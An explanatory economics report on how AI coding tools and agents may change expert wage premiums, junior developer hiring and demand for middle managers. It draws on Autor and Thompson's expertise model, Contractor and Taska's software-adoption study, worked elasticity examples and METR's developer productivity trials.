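# How cheaper software work affects expert pay and the demand for middle managers

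## How cheaper software work can raise or lower expert pay

Most of the cost of a new program is paying people to design, write and check it. AI tools have been cutting that cost since 2022, when GitHub Copilot launched as an autocomplete tool that suggests the next lines while a developer types. Coding agents followed. They take an instruction, then plan, write, run and correct code over many steps. Economists and developers disagree about how this affects the expert wage premium, which is how much more an experienced, highly skilled worker earns than a less skilled one in the same field.

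### Two predictions about experts, and one question about managers

One view is that cheaper software work raises the pay premium for experts. AI writes the routine code, but deciding what to build, designing the system and judging whether the result is safe to release still require experienced people. Once code is cheap, their time limits how much software a company can finish, so employers bid for it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI tools displace clearly specified coding tasks and make architectural judgement more valuable, and so hurt junior developers and offshore implementation teams most.

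On the other view, the premium shrinks because a good AI tool gives a beginner help close to what a senior colleague could offer. Lawyers might build legal software themselves, without hiring a programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, predict otherwise. They point out that enthusiasts made the same promise for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and argue that the real barrier was the judgement to make good decisions and answer for them, not syntax. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because those languages left all of the design to a person, and coding agents now do some of it.

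Both predictions depend on how scarce the expertise is. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares crossing guards, whose median earnings are $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, whose median is $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but few people can do the controller's job. Expertise pays when it serves a goal that has market value and few people have it. Their longer essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), explains how automation changes that scarcity. If a machine takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls if the machine takes over the hard parts, because more people then qualify.

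The same task can be simple for one worker and hard for another. Basic coding, for example, is routine for senior engineers but is the main skill junior engineers are paid for. Autor and Thompson therefore expect a tool that does basic coding to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay, possibly while drawing more people into the field. They use medicine as an example of how the pay gap between more and less expert workers could narrow. Diagnosis is among a doctor's most expert tasks. If AI does it well, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners may earn more by taking on work that rules now reserve for doctors.

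Middle managers supervise others and report to a more senior manager. They pass on information, coordinate work and decide how to handle exceptions. If AI takes over much of the coordinating, each manager can supervise more people and a firm needs fewer layers of management; *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives this result in a formal model. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) adds that some consequential decisions still need a person, so the demand for managers falls towards a minimum above zero. But cheap software could also raise the demand for managers, because a firm that builds far more of it has more projects to coordinate.

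### Who does what in a software team

A junior developer typically gets small, well-specified jobs, such as fixing a bug, adding a field to a form or writing tests for a function somebody else designed. A senior developer decides how the parts of a system fit together, splits large problems into small ones and reviews what others write. The engineering manager is the middle manager here, and hires, assigns work, settles conflicts over priorities and is responsible for delivery. The product manager decides what the software should do and for whom, and usually does not supervise developers.

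New code takes a while to reach users. A developer first submits it as a pull request, a set of changes for review before it joins the main program. In large firms, according to Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), colleagues then review the change, automated tests check it against existing systems, a scan looks for security holes and someone approves the release. Writing the code is often the smaller part of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. They divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering, and say that AI has shrunk the executing part but left the other two largely unchanged.

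A developer might ask a coding agent for a button that exports a customer list. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, fixes any failures and submits a pull request. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), people still design the architecture, make the product decisions and oversee the work, even where agents write much of the code. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) liked agents for their speed but still cared a lot about correct and readable code.

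EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October 2026, agents at OpenAI working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Models do less well on work that no automatic test can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the evaluation group METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models' attempts as borderline.

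### Why productivity, employment and pay can move apart

AI is a complement to a worker if it makes that worker's time more valuable, and a substitute if it does the worker's job instead. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers for whom AI is a perfect substitute and finds that their wage equals the price of AI, because no employer would pay $50 for an hour of work that AI can do for $5. On a software team, AI can be a substitute for one person and a complement to another.

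The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If extra code could replace careful review, a firm could solve its quality problems with more cheap code and do without expensive reviewers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is a poor replacement for software engineers, so they expect cheap code to leave plenty of work for people.

The effect on expert pay also depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If it is above one, total spending on software rises as the price falls; if it is below one, total spending falls. Demand for food has a low elasticity. People eat roughly the same number of calories however cheap food becomes, so mechanisation eliminated most farm jobs. In software, employment has grown so far. Narayanan and Kapoor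 estimate that the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold, while the number of programmers in the United States has risen from almost none around 1950 to millions. This is good evidence about the past seventy years but weaker evidence about any single company over the next two, since a company may have only a few things worth building.

A worker can become more productive but less valuable if the company has only a short list of high-value work. Suppose a developer fixes one bug an hour and each fix is worth $100 to the company. With AI, the developer fixes two an hour. But the company starts with the most valuable fixes, and once those run out, the next ones are worth only $45 each. The developer's hourly output has doubled, but the value of an hour's work has fallen from $100 to $90.

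Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions when the supply of qualified people changes. When a job becomes harder to qualify for, Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise and employment to fall, since fewer people can do it. When it becomes easier, they expect more people to enter and pay to fall. A boom in demand, by contrast, raises both pay and employment. So a rise in senior pay alone does not show whether firms want more senior developers or whether fewer people can now do the job.

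Raymond and Dillon distinguish three effects of cheaper software work that happen at once inside a firm: the firm produces more software, needs fewer hours for the software it already makes, and moves tasks between junior and senior roles. Headcount shows only the net result. Raymond and Dillon also found that large firms adopting Copilot hired fewer junior software engineers, even though novices tend to gain the most speed in experiments with generative AI.

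### A worked example

Suppose a feature needs 60 hours of coding at $50 an hour and 40 hours of expert design and review at $100 an hour. The coding costs $3,000 and the expert work costs $4,000, for a total of $7,000. If AI cuts the coding hours by 80%, to 12, the coding costs $600. The expert work still costs $4,000, so the total falls to $4,600.

If price changes in proportion to cost, hourly rates stay the same and the elasticity of demand is constant, the number of features customers buy is multiplied by (new cost ÷ old cost)<sup>−e</sup>, where e is the elasticity. With e at 1.5, the multiplier is (4,600 ÷ 7,000)<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 1.88. Every feature still needs 40 expert hours, so total expert hours rise by 88%. Each feature needs a fifth of the coding hours it did before, so total coding hours fall by 62% (1.88 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.38). With e at 0.3, expert hours rise by only 13%.

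The experts gain in both cases because the example assumes that AI doesn't reduce the hours they spend on each feature. If AI halves those hours too, to 20, the cost per feature drops to $2,600, and whether the experts gain depends on the elasticity.

| What AI does | Cost per feature | Elasticity of demand | Features bought | Total expert hours | Total coding hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts coding hours by 80% | $4,600 | 0.3 | +13% | +13% | −77% |
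| Cuts coding hours by 80% | $4,600 | 1.5 | +88% | +88% | −62% |
| Also halves expert hours | $2,600 | 0.3 | +35% | −33% | −73% |
| Also halves expert hours | $2,600 | 1.5 | +342% | +121% | −12% |

Experts lose a third of their hours at an elasticity of 0.3, but their hours more than double at 1.5. Their hours stay the same at about 0.7, well below the value of one at which spending on software would hold steady. Coding hours fall in every row, and would grow only if the elasticity were above about 3.8 in the first scenario or about 1.6 in the second.

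This example leaves out the cost of AI tools. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that heavy use of agents costs $500 to $2,000 per developer per month. At $2,000 a month and 160 working hours, tools add $650 to the cost of the 52 hours that remain in the first scenario. The feature then costs $5,250, and at an elasticity of 1.5, expert hours rise by 54% instead of 88%. Tool costs can be much higher at the frontier. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports researchers using up to $23,000 of agent computing in a day. Expert hours per feature could also go up. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* allows 45 to 90 minutes for writing the specification of a medium-sized feature, on top of the time senior developers spend verifying AI suggestions.

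The example so far has assumed fixed hourly rates, but pay depends on how many experts are available to work those hours. In the first scenario, each feature takes 40 expert hours. If no new experts appear, the industry cannot deliver more features than before, so customers will still pay $7,000 for each one. Coding takes $600 of that, which leaves $6,400 for 40 hours of expert work, or $160 an hour. Experts used to earn twice the coding rate and now earn 3.2 times that rate. This result is the same at either elasticity, but the elasticity determines how many new experts it would take to bring their rate back to $100. The number of experts would have to grow by 13% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 88% at 1.5.

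Because each feature now needs half as many expert hours, the same experts can deliver twice as many features. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers will buy that many at about $4,410 each, and the expert rate rises to about $190 an hour. At 0.3, they would not buy twice as many until the price fell below $700, which would leave the experts about $5 an hour. Many of them would have found other work long before their pay fell that far.

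### Tasks, demand and training

Three questions remain that the arithmetic cannot settle: which tasks AI takes, how far demand grows, and how fast new experts can be trained.

Which tasks AI takes over depends partly on which work can be checked reliably. Agents do best where a test can show whether they have succeeded, which is true of much of the 60 hours of coding but less of the 40 hours of design and review. But the boundary has moved within a single year, and anyone who thinks the expert hours are safe has to explain why it will stop. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer, which is that once a firm can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, and the valuable human decisions move up a level. They add that someone must be accountable for what a team ships, which a society can require regardless of what the tools can do.

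The elasticity of demand probably differs between buyers. When the price of software work falls, a start-up with a hundred ideas and two developers will buy much more of it, while a bank that needs one payroll system will mostly keep the savings.

Training is the slowest of the three and the most likely to go wrong. Senior developers learned to judge code by writing a lot of it in paid junior jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating entry-level work destroys the means of producing future experts. Autor and Thompson are less worried. They grant that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, but medicine has residencies, the trades have apprenticeships and pilots have simulators, and software could build something similar if experts are valuable enough. Someone has to pay for that training, though, and a firm that spends two years training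 a junior developer may lose them to a competitor. While firms wait for one another to do the training, existing experts become scarcer, which makes the $160 rate in the example easier to sustain.

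## What earlier software did to the pay of clerks and professionals

Decades before coding agents, computers made some office workers scarcer and better paid, and others easier to replace. Autor and Thompson found that computers had opposite effects on accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. In 1980 both groups spent much of the day on work that followed fixed rules. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, drew up inventories and worked out prices. Computers then took over much of this work in both jobs.

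| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

Over 38 years, inventory clerks went from earning more than accounting clerks to earning about a third less. Average real pay across all the occupations in the study rose by about a quarter in that time. Relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay rose by only about a tenth, while inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30%.

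### What remains when software takes part of a job

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the work that computers left for the clerks to do. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that took training, while inventory clerks still had to count, weigh and stock goods, which almost anyone can do.

Their formal model ranks workers by expertise. Each worker can do any task at or below their own level, but none above it. Every occupation combines easy and hard tasks, and a worker must be able to do all those that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

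Suppose an accounting clerk spends half the week entering figures and half tracing errors, and software takes over the data entry. The clerk can now trace errors all week and find about twice as many. If businesses want that many more errors traced, the clerk's time becomes more valuable and pay rises. People who can enter figures but not trace errors no longer qualify for the job, so the higher pay attracts few newcomers. Employers also stop hiring people mainly for data entry, which leaves fewer clerking jobs at higher pay.

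In the strict version of the model, the number of people in such a job stays level while employment grows in the jobs that have become easier, so only its share of employment shrinks. In fact, the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million. Autor and Thompson acknowledge a simpler possible explanation in a footnote: businesses may need only so much bookkeeping, so faster clerks leave less work for others. The model excludes this by assuming that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above one.

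Falling demand alone would normally lower pay, so the clerks' higher pay is evidence for the expertise explanation. But average pay would also rise if the least skilled clerks lost their jobs and the better-paid ones stayed, even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson looked for both effects across all occupations and found signs of each, but could not measure them precisely enough to tell them apart. The higher average therefore doesn't show whether a clerk who already had the job in 1980 got a raise.

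Automating the hard tasks has the opposite effect. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing calculations that once required training. Many more people could then do the job, and the newcomers held down existing workers' pay. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives taxi driving as another example. Drivers once needed detailed knowledge of local streets, but satellite navigation made it unnecessary. There are now many more drivers, and they earn less.

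In the model, this fall in pay is sudden. As machines take over tasks, from the least expert to the most, pay in an occupation keeps rising until they take its last expert task. Pay then drops to the level of unskilled work, and employment jumps. Real jobs rarely have one last expert task, so a real decline would probably be slower. Still, on this theory a rising wage doesn't show that a job is safe, because pay also rises before the drop.

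Automation's effect on a job can also reverse. Warehouse software first took over much of the thinking in inventory work at companies such as Amazon. In their essay, Autor and Thompson note that Amazon now plans to use robots in place of more than half a million warehouse jobs over the coming decades. Robots would do the lifting and stocking, and the remaining jobs could be fewer but more technical and better paid.

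### Measuring expertise by the words in job descriptions

To test the theory on more than two jobs, Autor and Thompson scored how expert each task is from the wording of official job descriptions. Experts use uncommon words specific to their field, so a word counts as expert if it is rare and its field is easy to predict. "Elasticity" qualifies because it nearly always indicates economics, whereas "pernicious" is also rare but appears in law, medicine and journalism.

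They used an existing index of word frequency, on which "color" scores 61.0 and "luminance", which is about a thousand times rarer, scores 30.5. They subtracted each score from 100 so that a higher number means more expertise, then averaged the results over the words in each task and over the tasks in each occupation. They used a list of words familiar to ten-year-olds to help correct the scores of words such as "mop", which is rare in print but doesn't indicate expertise.

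They then compared the tasks in the government's occupational dictionary of 1977 with those in its O\*NET database for 2018. The two sources almost never describe a task in the same words, so they matched tasks by meaning, using a language model that turns each description into a list of numbers. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems. Finally, they linked these changes to pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

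| Change in an occupation over a decade | Associated change in pay | Associated change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Gaining tasks therefore affects an occupation like a boom in demand for its workers, while becoming more expert affects it like a shortage of qualified people. The two changes are only weakly related, so it is hard to infer much about pay from the number of tasks AI can do without also knowing how hard those tasks are.

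The pay gap between more and less expert occupations also grew. An occupation one standard deviation more expert than another paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. When Autor and Thompson control for education and broad type of work, the gaps are about 7% and 12%. These gaps are between occupations, so they do not measure the expert wage premium.

Taken alone, changes in expertise account for only about 3.5% of the variation in pay growth between occupations. Expertise rose faster in clerical work than in any other broad occupational group, but only by about 0.12 standard deviations over the whole period, which corresponds to about 2% higher pay at the estimated rate. The expertise measure is based on word counts, so it is rough and probably understates the true effect, but many other things plainly affected pay too.

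The measure also works badly for managers. Their job descriptions use phrases such as "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency", which contain no rare words, so the measure understates their expertise. Among managers and executives, occupations with higher scores paid slightly less. We can therefore learn little from this evidence about what software did to middle managers.

Autor and Thompson come closer to showing cause and effect by looking at routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down. These fell from half of all listed tasks in 1977 to about a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared. Relative pay rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell in those with a predicted loss.

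The employment result is less certain. Across all 300 occupations in this test, the estimated effect is close to zero, and it is clearly negative only when Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations in which employment collapsed. These are telephone operators, office machine operators, metalworking machine operators and textile machine operators. Automation and international trade account for almost all of the collapse. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that only people can do, so it does not apply to jobs that machines take over entirely.

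### The easy and hard tasks of a developer

A senior developer's easy tasks are the small, well-specified jobs that usually go to juniors, and the hard ones are design and review. If AI automates only the easy tasks, senior developers are in the same position as the accounting clerks, and their pay rises.

Junior developers lose the work they were qualified to do. If firms still have a use for people who cannot yet review or design, perhaps to try out new features and report problems, junior developers resemble inventory clerks, with more jobs at lower pay. Otherwise, they resemble telephone operators. Raymond and Dillon found that large firms hired fewer junior engineers after adopting Copilot, which fits the comparison with telephone operators better.

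Suppose instead that AI takes over design and review. People would still tell the agent what customers want, try out the result and go back to the customer when something is missing, but far more people can do that than can design a payment system. Like taxi drivers after satellite navigation, senior developers would see their pay fall towards everyone else's, while more people would make software for a living. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives both GPS-assisted driving and coding with Claude Code as examples of AI opening skilled work to people with less skill.

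Something like this may already be happening in a related job. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* classes IT systems administrators among the workers whose expert tasks AI can largely automate. This classification is based on a measure of which tasks AI could do, so it is a forecast about pay rather than a record of it.

AI is more likely to take over most of the reviewing than all of it. If an agent can approve nineteen changes out of twenty, someone must still judge the twentieth. In the model, every developer would then still need a reviewer's skill, so the job would stay hard to enter and pay would keep rising. But this assumes that the job's tasks can't be divided among different people. Autor and Thompson defend that assumption with the example of travel receipts. Filing them is easy, but only the traveller knows what each expense was for, so professionals file their own.

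Software teams can split their work much more easily. A firm could give every difficult review to one senior developer and let ten less experienced people run the agents. That reviewer might earn a great deal, but the firm would need fewer senior developers. Whether this works depends on how much a reviewer has to know about the reasons for a change. A reviewer can probably judge a new button on a customer list from the code alone, but to judge a redesign of the billing system, they may need to have been in the discussions that led to it.

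Developers are also gaining tasks, such as writing detailed specifications for agents and checking the code the agents produce. In Autor and Thompson's data, pay rose at least as much when an occupation gained expert tasks as when it lost easy ones. If the new tasks take experience, they would support senior pay even while AI takes over some of the older ones. But Autor and Thompson warn that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not the ones whose skills have lost value. A developer who was excellent at writing code by hand may not be especially good at specifying it for an agent.

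### How job adverts reveal software adoption

The clerks' jobs changed over 38 years, and software was only one of the causes. In *The Effect of Software Adoption on Skill Demand and Wage Inequality*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2025 conference, Contractor and Taska study a much shorter period around when a firm adopts a new kind of program. They use American job adverts from 2010 to 2019 that the data company Lightcast collected online. They count each combination of occupation, firm and metropolitan area as a single job, such as Walmart's accountants in one city.

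They sort the software named in the adverts into 97 types, from accounting packages to programming languages such as Java. A job counts as adopting a type when its adverts mention that type for the first time. Since a first mention could be an accident, they add four conditions:

- The job must have advertised at least two years earlier without mentioning the software.
- It must have advertised again, still without mentioning it, in the three months before the adoption.
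- It must advertise once more within three months afterwards.
- At least 10% of its adverts in the month of adoption must ask for the software.

Only about one in ten first mentions passes. Some of those still don't mark a new adoption, because a firm may have used a program for years before asking for it in an advert. Such errors would make the measured effects too small.

Contractor and Taska measure demand for a skill by the share of a job's adverts that contain certain keywords. "Teamwork" and "negotiation" indicate social skills, and "problem solving" and "statistics" indicate analytical skills. In a simple comparison of adverts before and after firms adopted the software, demand for social skills rises by 1.6 percentage points and demand for analytical skills by 1.4 points. But demand for skills had already been rising for years before adoption. A new manager or growing sales could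 also have led a firm both to buy software and to look for better people.

Contractor and Taska correct for other causes of rising skill requirements by looking elsewhere in the same firm. Suppose the accountants adopt QuickBooks and the sales department adopts nothing. If adverts for sales jobs also start to list more skills, something other than QuickBooks is probably the cause, and they subtract its estimated effect from the change in adverts for accountants. Because the sales adverts are only a rough guide to this hidden cause, Contractor and Taska also use the fact that a firm that will adopt software next year is probably already under the same pressure.

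After the correction, each new type of software raises the share of adverts asking for social skills by 1.1 points and for analytical skills by 0.8 points. The increase for social skills is about 18% of the difference between management jobs and jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The correction works only if the accountants' software does not change the skills that the sales department needs. When Contractor and Taska use an alternative measure of the hidden cause in the appendix, neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero.

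The appendix also reports that adoption raised the share of job adverts asking for management skills, such as supervision, leadership or mentoring, by about two percentage points. It had no significant effect on the years of experience employers asked for or on whether they required a degree. Ordinary business software thus seems to have increased demand for people who can work with and direct others, but not clearly for people with more experience.

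Firms also advertised about 30% more vacancies in the jobs that adopted software and about 5% more in other jobs. The increase suggests that the software was not mainly doing the workers' jobs for them, although some vacancies may have gone unfilled, and firms also advertise more when they replace staff more often.

### What a 20% fall in software prices does in the simulation

A single firm's adverts cannot show what happens to pay when thousands of firms adopt software at once and compete for the same workers. Contractor and Taska therefore build a model of the white-collar labour market. It has two groups of occupations, managers and STEM workers in one, and sales and administrative workers in the other. Each group's output in a firm depends on its labour and its software:

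output = [α(s + b)<sup>(γ−1)/γ</sup> + l<sup>(γ−1)/γ</sup>]<sup>γ/(γ−1)</sup>

Here l is labour, s is software, b is a basic level of technology that every firm has, and α is the weight of software in production. The key number is γ, the elasticity of substitution between software and labour. If γ were very high, software could do the whole job, while if it were close to zero, each additional worker would need additional software and each additional program would need another worker.

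Contractor and Taska estimate γ at about 0.75 for managers and STEM workers and 0.92 for sales and administrative workers. Both values are below one, so software complements workers in both groups, and more strongly in the better-paid one. But the estimate for managers and STEM workers has a standard error of 0.18, so the true value could be slightly above one or the same as the other group's.

Workers in the model differ in social and analytical skills, and they can take only jobs for which they meet both requirements. Using software raises these requirements by the amounts estimated from the adverts, so firms that use it must hire from a smaller pool and pay more. Accounting clerks' pay rose for the same reason in Autor and Thompson's model.

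In the main simulation, the price of software falls by 20%, about as much as it fell in real terms between 2010 and 2019. More firms adopt software, and each uses more of it. In jobs that use software, pay rises by about 20% for managers and STEM workers and by 12.5% for sales and administrative workers. According to the abstract, the high-wage group's pay advantage grows by 20 percentage points. The change is smaller in the main text, where the ratio between the two groups' pay rises from 1.17 to 1.24, but the accompanying chart shows that ratio between 1.9 and 2.7. These estimates are preliminary, and their direction is more reliable than their size.

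The gap within occupations also grows. Jobs that use software gain 12 points on jobs in the same occupation that do not, largely because some workers cannot meet the higher requirements. When Contractor and Taska remove those requirements from the model, overall inequality is about 5% lower, but the gap between the two occupational groups is slightly wider. This is because firms then adopt even more software, which benefits managers and STEM workers most.

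### Whether AI breaks the simulation's assumptions

The assumption most at risk of being wrong is that software raises skill requirements, though most studies of earlier office software support it or are at least consistent with it. Dillender and Forsythe study software for office support staff and find that these workers' pay rose relative to that of other workers, with the graduates among them gaining most. Atalay and co-authors find that technologies such as Microsoft Office and Java widened the pay gap between more and less educated workers (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *New technologies, occupational tasks, and earnings inequality in the United States*). Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) find that firms adopting information technology asked for more varied skills and paid more at every skill level. This widened pay gaps between firms, but it doesn't show that experts pulled ahead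 of their own colleagues.

Conventional software does not always favour more skilled workers. *Software Adoption, Employment Composition, and the Skill Content of Occupations* (Almeida, Fernandes and Viollaz, 2020) studies Chilean firms between 2007 and 2013. Firms that adopted complex software for managing clients, production or administration shifted employment from professional and technical workers to administrative and unskilled ones. An agent that explains code and corrects a beginner's mistakes is more likely than a client database to reduce the skill needed for a job. If it did, the simulation's entry barrier would work in reverse, because more people would qualify for jobs that use software and the premium those jobs pay would shrink.

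AI could also change γ, because Contractor and Taska estimated it on programs that still needed a person to operate them, and a coding agent needs much less operating. But γ would have to rise a long way before cheaper software reduced the demand for an occupation. In a model of this kind, when the price of software falls, a firm replaces some labour with software but also expands the work that has become cheaper. Their estimate of how easily one occupation's output replaces another's is about 3, so the expansion outweighs the replacement unless γ is above roughly 3. The threshold would be lower if all firms expanded at once and drove down the price of what they sell, an effect the simulation leaves out.

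Coding agents may have crossed that threshold for some junior tasks, where a firm can give an agent the same written request it would have given a person. They probably have not crossed it for design and review. The simulation cannot separate the two cases because it groups junior developers, senior developers and managers together. It also assumes that a worker who just meets a job's requirements is as productive as one who far exceeds them, so an expert wage premium cannot arise within a single job.

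The model also takes the price of software as given and includes only workers who use software, not those who make it. Cheaper software gives accountants and developers a cheaper tool, but it also lowers the price of what developers sell, and the simulation counts only the benefit. Contractor and Taska simulate a 20% fall in the price of software, whereas in the earlier worked example an 80% cut in coding hours lowered the cost of a feature by a third. The model's parameters come from a decade of gradual change, when workers had time to move into new jobs or learn the skills those jobs required.

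## How much faster experienced developers have become

The worked example assumed that AI cuts coding hours by 80%. Developers usually claim a smaller gain for their work as a whole. When the evaluation group METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, the median answer to one question was that AI had doubled the value of their work. Working twice as fast would cut the time a task takes by 50%. METR has run two trials that timed experienced developers with and without AI. Neither found a cut that large, but the first tested tools from early 2025, and the second probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most.

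### The 2025 trial in which AI slowed developers down

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it was ten years old with 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

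Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without any more work getting done, because AI tends to write longer code and people can split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomizing them and measuring the time each one took.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

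Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the AI's output. They were also idle more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help. They knew their projects so well that AI was of little help, and they lost the most time on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. With only 16 developers, the trial was too small to show how much each cause mattered.

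Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. They may have preferred an easier way of working even if it was slower, in which case using AI was not necessarily a mistake.

Three of the five causes (familiarity, complexity and unwritten knowledge) are conditions in which an expert has the greatest advantage over a tool. The result is therefore weak evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought AI might well save a lot of time. It is also weak evidence about later models because, of the five causes, better models are most likely to remove unreliable output.

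### The repeat trial and the tasks developers withheld

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were starting to use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 others joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR again chose at random which tasks they could do with AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
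|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so its results are compatible with no effect. Even the most favourable end of the range, a 38% fall in time, would mean developers worked only about 1.6 times as fast.

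But METR calls these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to be randomly assigned to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among participants surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to 16.4, more than doubling the developer's speed. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

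The missing tasks and developers therefore make the measured gain too small, and METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound. METR made the problem worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second. Some developers abandoned tasks they had to do by hand, and one completed none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long either task had taken.

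METR thinks withholding affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. Developers also chose what to withhold based on how much they expected AI to help, and in the first trial they were wrong about whether it would speed them up or slow them down. Still, they are much less likely to misjudge a large difference, such as two hours versus 20, than a smaller one, such as 80 minutes versus 119. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

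### Why a gain in speed can exceed the gain in value

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose an academic spends four hours, a tenth of the working week, using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and spends the rest of the week as before. Doing all of that week's work without AI would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, a speed gain of 3.9 times. But without AI, the academic would have spent those four hours on research. If the website is worth twice as much as that research, the value of the week's work has risen by only 10%.

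METR (2026) makes this distinction precise with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Writing a document takes an hour and so does writing a pull request, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer spends the same four hours writing eight of them. There are three ways to measure the gain:

- **On the old tasks:** four documents and four pull requests used to take eight hours and now take six, a gain of 1.33 times.
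- **On the new tasks:** four documents and eight pull requests take eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 1.5 times.
- **In value:** the gain lies somewhere between those two figures and depends on how useful the additional pull requests are.

If value equals the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, a factor of 1.41. The three measures differ more as AI gets faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is a factor of 1.67 on the old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new tasks. Both "a 67% improvement" and "a tripling" would accurately describe this change.

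The value gain lies between the other two gains only if people know how much time AI saves them and divide their day sensibly. The developers in the first trial did not know how much time it saved them, and mistakes like theirs can even reverse the order. Measures of speed can also leave out some of the value, because AI lets people attempt important work they would otherwise not have tried.

This distinction matters for expert pay because an employer has little reason to pay more for work that gets done only because it has become cheap. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks".

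### What technical workers say about their own gains

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about the distinction. They had programmed for 12 years on average, but only 87 were software engineers. The rest included academics, PhD students, other researchers, founders and managers.

The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of the respondent without AI a team would need to hire as a replacement, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On the question METR repeated for different dates, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

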